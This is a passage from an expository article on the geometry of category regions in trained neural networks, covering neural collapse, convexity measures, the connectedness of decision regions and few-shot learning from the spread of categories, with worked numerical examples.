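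- **Alignment:** the final layer's weights for each category point in the same direction as the category's centroid.
- **Nearest centroid:** the network gives each activation the label of the nearest centroid.

Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of K centred centroids, each scaled to length 1. The centroids add up to zero because their average has been subtracted, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Expanding that square gives K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms equal to c. Hence K + K(K − 1)c = 0, and c = −1/(K − 1). The cosines can't all be lower than this, or the squared length would be negative.

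| Number of categories | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

The nearest-centroid rule largely follows from the other properties. The squared distance from an activation h to a centroid m is |h|² − 2h·m + |m|². If all centroids have the same length, the nearest centroid has the largest h·m. If the weights also point along the centroids and the biases are equal, the nearest centroid's category gets the highest score. The last layer then assigns labels exactly as the prototype rule from psychology does.

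Complete collapse would make the shape claim true of the training data in an extreme form, with each category shrunk to a point in the middle of its own cell. But all the angles between categories would also be equal, so "dog" would be as far from "wolf" as from "truck". Distances between categories would not reflect resemblance, and most of what proponents of the similarity-space view hoped to find would be lost.

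Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three network designs and seven image datasets with equal numbers of training examples in each category. Many of the models differed only in their learning rate. As collapse progressed, accuracy on new images and resistance to small perturbations improved. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) questions the link between collapse and performance on new images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, test images did not collapse as the training images did. The paper also reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance, both on similar images and after transfer to another task. Tight clusters of training examples are therefore weak evidence about where a network will place new images from the same category.

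### When collapse is the best solution

The most common mathematical explanation of collapse leaves out the early layers of the network. This *unconstrained features model* treats each example's last-layer activations as a list of numbers that training can set freely, along with the final weights. Researchers then look for the activations and weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty on large values.

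Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, restate one such result for squared error. It assumes at least as many dimensions as categories, equal numbers of examples in each category, penalties that are not too strong, and *one-hot* labels, which for three categories are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Under these assumptions, every best solution has no spread within categories, and its weights align with its centroids. The centroids form the simplex arrangement after their average is subtracted. Similar results have been proved for other losses.

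The spread disappears because any solution with spread can be improved by moving the activations in each category to their average. For example, if two dogs have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), moving both to (1, 1) reduces the sum of their squared lengths from 8 to 4, so the penalty falls. The squared error can't rise, because the error at an average point is never more than the average of the errors.

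The argument doesn't depend on what the examples look like, so the best solution would be just as compact if someone had shuffled the labels. The theory therefore explains why training favours tight clusters, but not why a new example of a dog would fall in the dog cluster. It also applies only to networks flexible enough to place every training example freely.

Massion and colleagues show that some parts of collapse depend on the *label encoding*, the list of numbers that stands for each category. The spread disappears under any encoding. Alignment can fail, because rotating all the label vectors rotates the best weights but leaves the best activations unchanged. When the categories have equal numbers of examples, a weaker form of alignment holds, in which the weights match the centroids after a suitable rotation or reflection. It is not yet known which encodings lead to the symmetric arrangement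 in this model. Massion and colleagues describe the result as unproven even for *label smoothing*, a common variant that moves each one-hot label slightly towards an even split, although experiments with a different loss support it.

### The effect of the optimiser

A proof about the best solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined how the result depends on the *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts the weights. They carried out more than 3,900 training runs, mostly with two small image networks on three datasets.

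Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Adam, another common optimiser, rescales the step for each weight according to its recent history. Both are often combined with *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero. Adam includes the decay in the step before rescaling the step, whereas a variant called AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD and Adam approached collapse but those trained with AdamW did not. The table shows how much each measure fell during training for one network, a ResNet-9 that sorted pictures of clothing.

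| Optimiser | Spread within categories | Departure from symmetry | Misalignment of weights and centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −99.3% | −63.0% | −75.1% |
| Adam | −99.5% | −63.9% | −79.5% |
| AdamW | −97.2% | −32.4% | −45.2% |

AdamW still removed most of the spread, though it left four to five times as much as the other two optimisers. Its larger failure was in symmetry and alignment, so the choice of optimiser matters less to whether categories form compact regions than the title might suggest.

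Zhao and colleagues trace the difference to the sum of the final layer's weight vectors. Complete collapse requires this sum to be zero, since the weights align with centroids that add up to zero. With the usual classification loss, the gradients for the categories add up to zero, so an SGD step on the loss leaves the sum of the weights unchanged and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Rescaling each gradient separately breaks this cancellation. For instance, 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4 add up to zero, but if an optimiser keeps only their signs, the steps 1, −1 and −1 add up to −1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum of the weights does not vanish under a simplified form of AdamW that uses only signs. That proof, unlike the one for SGD, relies on the unconstrained features model.

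The training loss does not determine the geometry either. Two runs in the same study used different amounts of momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next. They reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

### More categories than dimensions

A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions. An image classifier with 1,000 categories and 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer has enough dimensions, but a language model usually does not. Its categories are the possible next *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest version of GPT-2 computes scores for 50,257 tokens from 768 activations, so it cannot reach the fully symmetric arrangement. Different tokens can also often follow the same words, which prevents a model from reaching the zero training error at which collapse normally begins.

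Two dimensions are enough to give any number of categories a region each. If the weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each category has the highest score in its own wedge, and with 1,000 categories each wedge is 0.36° wide. But the number of dimensions does limit which regions can share a border, which matters when more than one answer is correct.

Suppose a model can predict only four tokens and has no biases, with the weights (1, 0) for "mat", (0, 1) for "floor", (−1, 0) for "couch" and (0, −1) for "roof". After "The cat sat on the", it should give "mat" and "couch" a probability of one half each. An activation (a, b) produces the scores a, b, −a and −b, in that order. "Mat" and "couch" tie only if a is zero, but then "floor" or "roof" scores at least as high, so no activation gives the right prediction. The region where "mat" scores highest touches the region where "couch"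 does only at the origin, where all four tokens tie.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove more generally that a final softmax layer can represent every even split among k tokens if and only if its input has at least 2k dimensions. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more tokens than dimensions, and that the earlier layers can produce any activation. It also allows the scores to grow without limit so that the probability of the other tokens approaches zero. By this standard, 768 dimensions would be enough for any even split among up to 384 tokens.

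The proof restates the problem in terms of a different polytope, the shape spanned by the tokens' weight vectors. An activation defines a direction, and the tokens with the highest score are the corners farthest out in that direction. Two tokens can tie for the highest score, with no other token, only if an edge joins their corners. Opposite corners of a square, for example, have no edge between them. A polytope is *k-neighbourly* if every set of up to k corners forms a face. Every pair of corners shares an edge in a tetrahedron, but not in any three-dimensional polytope with five or more corners.

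The geometry also explains how a token can have no region. In one dimension, three tokens with weights −1, 0 and 1 have scores −h, 0 and h at a point h, so the middle token never has the highest score by itself. Zucchet and colleagues' model has no biases, but a bias of 1 for the middle token would give it the region between −1 and 1.

The lower limit of 2k dimensions comes from Radon's theorem, which states that any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups so that the shapes they span overlap. In the square, the groups are the ends of the two diagonals, which cross at the centre. If "mat" and "couch" alone had the highest score, every mixture of their weight vectors would have that score, including the crossing point. But the crossing point is also a mixture of "floor" and "roof", so it would have a lower score, which is a contradiction. The smaller group contains at most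 half of the n + 2 points, so with fewer than 2k dimensions it has k or fewer tokens, and these cannot tie for the highest score alone.

The proof that 2k dimensions are enough gives each token a different number t and the weights t, t², t³ and so on. A token's score is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the activations. To select the k tokens numbered t₁, …, tₖ, the proof uses the polynomial −(t − t₁)²⋯(t − tₖ)², which is zero for those tokens and negative for all the others. This polynomial has degree 2k, so it needs 2k activations. Its constant term can be dropped because it adds the same amount to every token's score.

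This arrangement is fragile because the margins by which the selected tokens outscore the others shrink quickly as k grows, so a small error in the activation can change which tokens are selected. Zucchet and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(V/k), where V is the vocabulary size, is enough to tolerate small errors. This number grows mainly with the number of tokens that must tie, and only slowly with the total number of categories.

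Experiments with small transformers are consistent with this. When Zucchet and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, predictions improved where many continuations were possible and barely changed where only one was. They also tested OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a larger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. Among contexts that were about equally common, those with a larger number of plausible continuations were harder for the smaller model to predict. Limited dimensions are only one possible cause, because the same paper shows that ambiguous predictions also take longer to learn and are more affected by random variation in the training text.

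## Measured shape of category regions in trained classifiers

The proof that decision regions are convex applies only near a network's output. In earlier layers, whether a category is close to convex depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to measure it. Tětková and colleagues did so in networks for images, sound, text, body movement and blood cells. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. An early version grouped activations by their true labels. The later one groups them by the label that the network predicts, so its scores describe decision regions rather than concept regions.

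### Two scores for convexity

The *Euclidean score* directly follows the definition of convexity. Researchers record a layer's activations for two inputs that the network labels "dog". They then feed each of ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between those activations into the rest of the network, as if the layer had produced it. If the network labels eight of the points "dog", the pair scores 0.8. The category's score is the average over many pairs.

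The score can change between layers, as it does in the one-input network from the previous section. Its category is all numbers with |x| > 1.5, so the line between the inputs −2 and 2 crosses the gap between the category's two pieces. Of ten evenly spaced points between the two inputs, only the outermost two, at about −1.64 and 1.64, get the category's label, so the pair scores 0.2. The hidden layer maps these inputs to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule there is h1 + h2 > 0.5, and the sum is 1 everywhere on the line between them, so the pair scores 1.

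A category can be split into two pieces and still have an intermediate average score. If both inputs lie on the same side of the gap in half the pairs, and those pairs score 1 while the other half score 0.2, the category's score is 0.6.

Straight lines also pass through points that no input produces, such as (0.5, 0.5) in that hidden layer. The *graph score* uses only the activations of real inputs. Tětková and colleagues link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, then find the shortest route along these links between two activations with the same label. The pair's score is the share of activations between them on that route that also have that label. Two directly linked activations score 1, and two with no route between them score 0.

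Suppose five dogs form a horseshoe, with A at (0, 0), B at (0, 2), C at (2, 3), D at (4, 2) and E at (4, 0), and a cat is in its opening at (2, 0). If each animal is linked to its two nearest neighbours instead of ten, the links form a ring from A through B, C, D, E and the cat back to A.

| Pair of dogs | Shortest route | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | through B | 1 |
| A and D | through the cat and E | 0.5 |
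| B and E | through A and the cat | 0.5 |
| A and E | through the cat | 0 |

The other six pairs score 1, so the average over all ten pairs is 0.8. Without the cat, every route would run through dogs only and the score would be 1. The Euclidean score could still be low, because the straight line from A to E crosses the gap between the horseshoe's ends, which the network might label "cat".

Conversely, two clumps of dogs may sit at opposite ends of one long convex region, with cats just across the border in the middle. The straight line between the clumps stays inside the dog region, but the shortest route from neighbour to neighbour may go through the cats.

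### Results in five domains

All five networks had first been *pretrained* without human labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or a text. Tětková and colleagues then turned each network into a classifier in two ways. In one, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. In the other, they *fine-tuned* it, continuing to train most or all of its weights on labelled examples.

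| Domain | Network | Categories | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec | 1,000 ImageNet categories | 0.13% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 21-layer ResNet | 4 levels of activity | 25.05% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 9.15% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 20 newsgroup topics | 5.13% | 60% | 69% |
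| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 12.74% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

The column for random labels is the study's baseline. If labels are unrelated to position, each stop on a route has about a 1/C chance of having the right label, where C is the number of categories. Every measured score was significantly higher. The scores mostly rose from early layers to late ones, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. For blood cells, the graph score in the last layer was 78.4% in the frozen network and 98.9% after fine-tuning.

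Random labels are an easy baseline to beat, however. Any network that gives similar inputs similar activations will put many examples of a category next to one another, and an untrained network may do this to some extent. In the wrist-sensor network, the Euclidean score was already about 80% at the first stage measured. Beating this baseline therefore shows that the labels are not scattered at random, but not how much of the convexity comes from training. The rise after fine-tuning is better evidence of the effect of training, because the same network is measured on the same data before and after.

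The Euclidean score must reach 100% in the last layer because softmax decision regions are provably convex, so it is informative only in earlier layers. The graph score has no such guarantee, and in several domains it stayed below 100% even in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some decision regions contain separate groups of examples. In the text network, closely related topics were so near each other that the shortest path between two posts on one topic sometimes passed through posts on another.

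The two scores correlated at 0.57 across categories, so they measure related but different things. Neither measures compactness. The supplement to the published article describes a toy network whose three units divide a plane into seven polytopes. The zebras form one unbroken area and have a graph score of 1, yet pairs of zebras differ, on average, in the on-off state of 1.8 of the three units.

Scores from different domains are not directly comparable because they depend on the number of categories and the number of examples in each. In the supplement, Tětková and colleagues correct for the number of categories, C, with (score − 1/C)/(1 − 1/C), which sets the random baseline to zero. A raw score of 60% becomes 47% with four categories but remains about 60% with a thousand.

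### Convexity before fine-tuning and accuracy after it

If convex categories are easier to learn, as Gärdenfors's theory suggests, then a fine-tuned network should be good at recognizing categories that were already convex after pretraining. Tětková and colleagues tested this with each category's *recall*, the share of its true examples that the fine-tuned network labels correctly. In the preprint, recall correlated with the earlier graph score at 0.22 ± 0.06 and with the earlier Euclidean score at 0.24 ± 0.06. Margins that narrow imply about a thousand categories, so nearly all the data must have come from ImageNet.

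These correlations are weak. A straight-line fit accounts for 5% or 6% (the square of the correlation) of the variation. If convexity and recall both followed bell curves, the more convex of two randomly chosen categories would have the higher recall about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The published figures are similar. The supplement gives a correlation of 0.265 between recall and the graph score, averaged over layers, for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The graph score therefore explains 7% of the variation in recall. With so many categories, this correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. Recall's correlations with three estimates of how many dimensions a category's activations fill did not exceed 0.083.

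The supplement also fits a straight line relating recall to the last layer's graph scores within each domain. Convexity accounted for 7% of the variation in recall among image categories, 12% among newsgroup topics, 18% among blood cells and less than 1% among spoken digits. It accounted for 69% among levels of activity, but a line through four points can easily fit that well by chance. A single fit to all the domains, with only 50 of the image categories, accounted for 27%. Some of that may reflect differences between domains, because the scores depend on the number of categories.

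Distinctiveness could also explain the association. A distinctive category, such as zebras, may be both convex after pretraining and easy to recognise after fine-tuning because nothing else looks like it. To show that convexity itself helps, researchers would have to make a category more convex without making it more distinctive, which the study did not attempt. The result is also only indirect evidence about learning from few examples, the benefit Gärdenfors stressed. The text network, for instance, was fine-tuned on 10,000 posts.

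In the university's article about the work, Jensen makes a stronger claim, that "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn" a specialist task. This is a claim about differences between models or tasks, but the correlations compare categories, mostly within a single image model. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, says more cautiously in the same article that a network is more likely to learn a category accurately if the category is already convex. The data support this if "more likely" means only slightly more likely.

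### Convexity and human judgements of similarity

A network could have convex categories that people would find strangely arranged. For example, apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes might form four convex groups with the apples next to the cars, though people would put the apples nearer the lemons. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) examined whether convexity and agreement with human similarity judgements go together in practice.

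The researchers used a collection of 4.7 million human answers about which of three pictures is the odd one out. For a network, they found the two pictures whose activations pointed in the most similar directions and counted the third as the network's answer. Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time, and people agree with one another only 67% of the time. The researchers also computed the graph score for 27 broad categories that people had assigned to the pictures. These scores describe concept regions because the labels came from people.

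The study covered six image transformers, each in a pretrained and a fine-tuned version. In the first half of the layers, convexity and agreement with people rose together, and models with more of one tended to have more of the other. In the late layers of the fine-tuned versions, the correlation became strongly negative. With only six models in each group, the exact correlations are not very reliable, but the effect of fine-tuning on the last layer is plain from the individual models:

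| Model | Convexity before and after | Agreement with people before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% → 72.5% | 34.7% → 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% → 68.3% | 34.5% → 44.5% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% → 64.8% | 37.0% → 38.3% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% → 71.7% | 37.0% → 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% → 66.3% | 41.2% → 33.8% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% → 71.8% | 41.8% → 35.4% |

Fine-tuning made the categories more convex in every model, but it reduced both data2vec models' agreement with human judgements, in one case almost to chance. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier may not need to preserve similarities between categories to separate them. Neural collapse would also remove these similarities, since it puts all categories at equal angles.

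The researchers also tested the reverse by training a linear transformation of the activations to match the human answers, then measuring convexity again. In the last layer of the pretrained models, agreement rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points and convexity by 3.1, though convexity fell in one of the six models. In most of the fine-tuned models, convexity fell slightly. Aligning categories with human answers therefore seems to make them slightly more convex in some networks, but increasing convexity does not reliably improve alignment.

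### Paths between images with the same label

Other researchers have studied decision regions in input space. The usual starting point is the search for same-label paths in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. The network was CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The search covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three situations:

- Both images were ordinary photographs with the same predicted label.
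- One was a photograph and the other was an image of something else, with a small alteration that made the network give it the same label.
- One was a photograph and the other was random noise, altered in the same way.

The search found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight. This suggests that each label has one connected region, though the method checks only sampled points along each path. Each region also contains far more than examples of its category. The "puma" region includes altered noise with no puma in it, so the region can be connected even if the images of pumas do not form a connected group.

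Results along straight lines between images were more mixed. A random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it. If the regions were convex, blends of any number of images with the same label would keep it, so the regions are connected but not convex. However, these blends are not natural images. An even blend of two puma photographs looks like a double exposure, and a network that labels it as something else may still label ordinary photographs correctly.

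Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, studied a smaller network that distinguished ships from planes, and checked straight lines between images along their full length. Among the test images of ships that the network classified correctly, 89% of the lines between pairs stayed in the "ship" region. The image with the fewest such lines had them to 220 others, and a chain of one or more such lines joined every pair.

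That figure is specific to an easy case. The network had only two categories, so a line leaving one region could only enter the other. Its input was 200 numbers summarising each picture (wavelet coefficients) rather than the pixels, and its test accuracy was 84%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also describe the region as star-shaped, but chains of lines do not establish that, because a star-shaped region must contain a single point with an unbroken straight line to every other point in the region. They also drew lines between points exactly on the border, where the two categories tie. If either region were convex, each line would stay on one side. In three of the four examples they plot, the pattern was more complicated.

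Connectedness may also be easy to achieve in a space with so many dimensions. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found that different images with similar predictions were generally connected, and that the paths between them were nearly straight in trained models. They conjecture that such connections exist even in untrained models, and they base this on *percolation theory*, the mathematics of how randomly scattered pieces join up.

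If the cells of a flat square grid are coloured at random, the red ones form a connected cluster that spans the grid once they make up about 59% of the cells. On a three-dimensional grid, 31% is enough, because each cell has more neighbours. With a large number of dimensions d, the threshold is close to 1/(2d). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the threshold is near 0.016%. A hundred colours could each take 1% of the cells, and all of them would span the grid. A neural network doesn't colour its input space at random, but the example shows that regions can be connected without any training and without any resemblance between the pictures in them.

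### Filling loops

A connected region can still have a hole. In a ring-shaped region, a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region in which every loop can shrink to a point is *simply connected*. Gärdenfors's argument about agreement between speakers gave a reason to expect regions without holes. Checking whether regions are simply connected tests that argument only partially, because a hollow shell has a hole and is still simply connected.

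Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this by trying to stretch a surface across each loop:

1. Take four images with the same predicted label and join them into a loop, using the path method from the CaffeNet study.
2. Fill the loop with a sheet of blended images. The middle of the sheet contains a quarter of each of the four.
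3. Check the labels at sampled points. If any are wrong, divide the sheet into four patches, and alter any new interior corner with the wrong label just enough to give it the right one.
4. Repeat for each patch until all its sampled points have the right label, or until its corners do and are so close together that they differ by at most about half a brightness step per pixel, where a pixel has 256 possible levels.

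If some patches still fail after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved. In each of six ImageNet classifiers, Swaminathan and Akgün tried 1,000 loops, one for each predicted label, and filled all 6,000.

A test on an artificial region with a known hole checked whether the method could detect one. The region was a ring in two of its 3,072 dimensions and unlimited in the others. When the hole had a radius of 12 brightness steps, a loop around it remained unresolved, with 14,732 patches still failing at the end, while a loop that did not go around it needed one patch. The method detected holes with a radius of half a step or more but missed those of a quarter of a step or less. The 6,000 successes are therefore good evidence that the loops tested do not go around large holes, but they do not rule out small holes or holes elsewhere in the region. A closer check of two filled loops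 found the right label at 8,444 of 8,450 points, and all six errors were inside patches that the method had accepted because they were small.

The same experiment provides strong evidence against convexity. If a region were convex, the first sheet would always pass, because every point on it is a blend of four images from the region. The highest pass rate for the first sheet was 41.5% of labels, in the transformer Swin-T. In DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, the rate was only 6.5%. Each failure shows that the label's region in input space is not convex, so more than half of the regions in each of the six classifiers are non-convex.

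The alterations that kept the sheets inside the region were also small. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined in detail, no corner moved by more than a tenth of the half-step limit. Nobody could see the difference between the altered and unaltered blends. Loops may therefore be easy to fill because points with the right label lie very close to points with the wrong one, not because the blends resemble the category.

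Training appears to make loops easier to fill. In two small networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the method filled all 2,000 loops. In two untrained networks of the same design, it filled 877 of 1,520, or 58%. The comparison has two weaknesses. An untrained network gives nearly every picture the same label, so the researchers subtracted each category's average score to get a variety of labels, which produced regions different from the network's own. An unfilled loop also doesn't prove there is a hole, because a finer or longer search might have filled it.

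Once training was under way, there was no sign that loops were easier to fill when the networks classified better. Swaminathan and Akgün saved both networks after 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes through the training data. Accuracy rose from about 25% to 68%, but the typical number of patches needed to fill a loop went up and down. In one network it fell from about 25,900 to 6,500 between the first and third passes, then rose to 16,000 by the thirtieth.

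## How the spread of a category predicts learning from few examples

A category can occupy one connected region and still be so spread out that a few examples give little idea of where its centre is. Three quantities can predict how accurately a simple learner will learn a new category from one or five examples: how far the category's examples lie from their centroid, how many directions they vary in, and how far away the centroids of other categories are. Some of the predictions conflict with the natural assumption that a good category is a tight cluster.

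### Early simulations of category learning

People find two shades of yellow more alike than a yellow and a green whose wavelengths differ by the same amount. *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1991) reports a similar effect in small neural networks.

The networks had eight inputs and between 2 and 12 hidden units. Their inputs represented eight "lines" of different lengths, encoded in one of six formats. In one format, a line of length 4 was the list 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. Each network first learned to reproduce its input, and the researchers measured the distance between the hidden-layer activations for every pair of lines. They then trained the network to give the four shorter lines one label and the four longer lines another, and measured the distances again. In all six formats, distances between lines in the same category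 shrank relative to distances between lines in different categories.

The effect persisted with 12 hidden units, so a shortage of units did not cause it. A smaller effect was present as soon as a network could sort the lines. When the researchers compared separate networks, instead of the same network before and after category training, the effect was weaker and did not appear in every format. Lines left out of the category training moved towards the rest of their category only in formats that gave neighbouring lines overlapping codes. The compression therefore reached new examples only when their inputs already resembled the trained ones.

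### Centroid, radius and dimension

The set of activations that all examples of a category produce is its *object manifold*. In mathematics a manifold is usually a smooth surface, but here it can be a loose cloud of points. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, describe each cloud by its centroid, its radius and its effective number of dimensions. All three come from a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each image. Here is such a matrix for four dogs and two units:

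| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 | Dog 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The centroid is (1, 1). Subtracting it from each column leaves the deviations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance, which is the average squared deviation, is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.

The squared radius, R², is the total variance, 2.5, so the radius is about 1.58. This is the typical distance of a dog from the centroid.

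The effective dimension, D, is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each axis. Here it is 2.5²/(2² + 0.5²), or about 1.47. D would be 2 if the dogs varied equally along both axes and 1 if they varied along only one. Real clouds are usually tilted, so researchers first rotate the axes until the deviations along different axes are uncorrelated. Sorscher and colleagues estimated an effective dimension of only about 35 for a typical category in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, which has 2,048 units.

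These numbers describe an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and contain no information about holes, bends or separate clumps.

### How many categories a flat boundary can separate

Suppose a layer has N units and we randomly assign each of P categories to one of two groups. When N is large, a flat boundary can almost always separate every example of one group from every example of the other if P/N is below a critical value, and almost never if it is above. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, call this value the *classification capacity*.

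Capacity is highest, at 2 categories per unit, when each category is a single point, so a sample of 4,096 units could handle 8,192 categories. If each category is instead a random collection of 100 points, the boundary has to place 100 times as many points correctly. Capacity then falls to 2/100, and the same units can handle about 82 categories.

Fewer categories can also be separated when each one varies without limit in D directions. The boundary must run parallel to all of these directions, or it would cut through a category. P categories therefore use up P × D of the N dimensions, and the remaining N − PD dimensions can separate 2(N − PD) points. Setting this equal to P gives P/N = 1/(D + ½). With 20 directions for each category, 4,096 units can separate about 200 categories, and with 80 directions they can separate only about 51.

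Real categories are limited in extent, so Cohen and colleagues define a radius and dimension suited to this problem. For each random grouping, the position of the best boundary depends on at most one *anchor point* from each category. This point lies in the *convex hull* of the category's cloud, the smallest convex shape that contains the cloud. Different groupings produce different anchor points. The radius measures how far these points typically lie from the category's centre, relative to the distance between centres, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread over. A ring and a filled disc have the same convex hull, so neither capacity nor a linear probe can distinguish them.

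Cohen and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, using the tenth of each category's images that the network classified most confidently. From the pixels to the last hidden layer, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. The theory gives a radius of about 1.46 for random points, so the categories in pixel space were hardly more organised than random points. Most of the gain in capacity came in the last layers. When they used all the images in each category, capacity rose from the level of random points to about ten times that.

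Capacity improved very little in an untrained AlexNet, and randomly reassigning the images to categories removed the improvement altogether, so the gain depended on both training and the real categories. Capacity recalculated with the radius fixed at its pixel value, so that only the dimension fell, still reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The fall in radius alone produced only a small improvement.

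*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) approximates capacity as (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R and D are the anchor-point versions of radius and dimension. With AlexNet's figures, capacity rises from about 0.02 at the start to 0.13 at the end, so 4,096 units could separate roughly 500 categories instead of 80. The paper also reports the same trends in ResNets and describes an extension of the theory to categories that vary in related directions.

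High capacity does not guarantee that a new photograph of a dog will land on the right side of the boundary. Li and colleagues therefore use the *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest anchor points, as a rough guide to accuracy on new images. For a fixed number of categories, the margin grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last hidden layer.

### Learning from one or five examples

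Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested it on 1,000 other categories, such as coatis and numbats. Without changing the network, they averaged its activations for a few images of each new category to make a prototype, then used the nearest-prototype rule to classify test images from each pair of new categories. The rule was correct 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. With five examples, it was correct only 56% of the time on activations from an untrained ResNet-50 and 66% on pixels.

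There were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Choosing among all 1,000 categories would be harder. As with a linear probe, the result also doesn't show that the network itself uses the rule.

A case with the default settings of the paper's simulations shows why the rule works. The centroids for dogs and cats are 1 unit apart, and every example is 2 units from its own centroid. Dogs vary equally in 50 directions and cats in 50 others, all at right angles to one another and to the line between the centroids.

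With one example of each category, that example is the prototype. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from a new dog to the cat prototype is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The squared distance to the dog prototype is 4 + 4 = 8 on average, but it varies with a standard deviation of 8/√50, or about 1.13, because both dogs deviate in the same 50 directions. The rule makes a mistake when the squared distance to the dog prototype is more than 9, which is 0.88 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, that happens about 19% of the time.

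With five examples, each prototype lies closer to its centroid. The two squared distances still differ by 1 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.51. A mistake now requires the difference to fall at least 1.98 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 2.4% of the time.

The general formula gives the number of standard deviations, called the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), for test images from category 1 when the alternative is category 2:

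SNR = ½ × [S + (R₂²/R₁² − 1)/m] / √[1/(mD₁) + V₂/m + V₁]

The terms are:

- **m** is the number of examples of each category.
- **S**, the signal, is the squared distance between the centroids divided by R₁².
- **R₂²/R₁² − 1**, the bias, is the relative difference between the squared radii of the two categories. It is negative if category 1 is the more spread out.
- **D₁** is the effective dimension of category 1.
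- **V₁ and V₂**, the signal–noise overlaps, measure how much each category varies along the line between the centroids. Each is S times the variance along that line, divided by R₁².

In the example, S is 1/4, D₁ is 50, and the bias and overlaps are zero. The SNR is 0.125/√(1/50) ≈ 0.88 for one example and 0.125/√(1/250) ≈ 1.98 for five, as before.

The formula omits some smaller sources of variation. Kishida's student course paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, rederives it with these included. In this example, they add nothing to the error when m is 1, but raise it from 2.4% to about 3.3% when m is 5.

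Overlap limits how far more examples can reduce the error. If the line between the centroids ran along one of the 50 directions in which both dogs and cats vary, V₁ and V₂ would each be 0.005. The error would then be about 24% with one example, 11% with five and 4% with an unlimited number. Some error would remain because part of the noise comes from the test images, and a better estimate of the centroids can't remove that part.

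### Why extra dimensions can help

In the example, dogs are 2 units from their own centroid, which is 1 unit from the cats' centroid. Two dogs are typically about 2.83 units apart, almost as far as a dog is from a cat (3 units), so the categories are not tight clusters. Five examples are still enough for about 97% accuracy.

This works because the variation is spread over many directions. Two dogs chosen at random differ from the dog centroid in nearly unrelated ways, so the distance between them is almost always close to its average. Even a small difference in average distance can therefore tell categories apart reliably. The table shows the predicted error as the number of directions changes, with the radius and signal held fixed.

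| Effective dimension | Error with one example | Error with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 19% |
| 50 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 3.9% | less than 0.01% |

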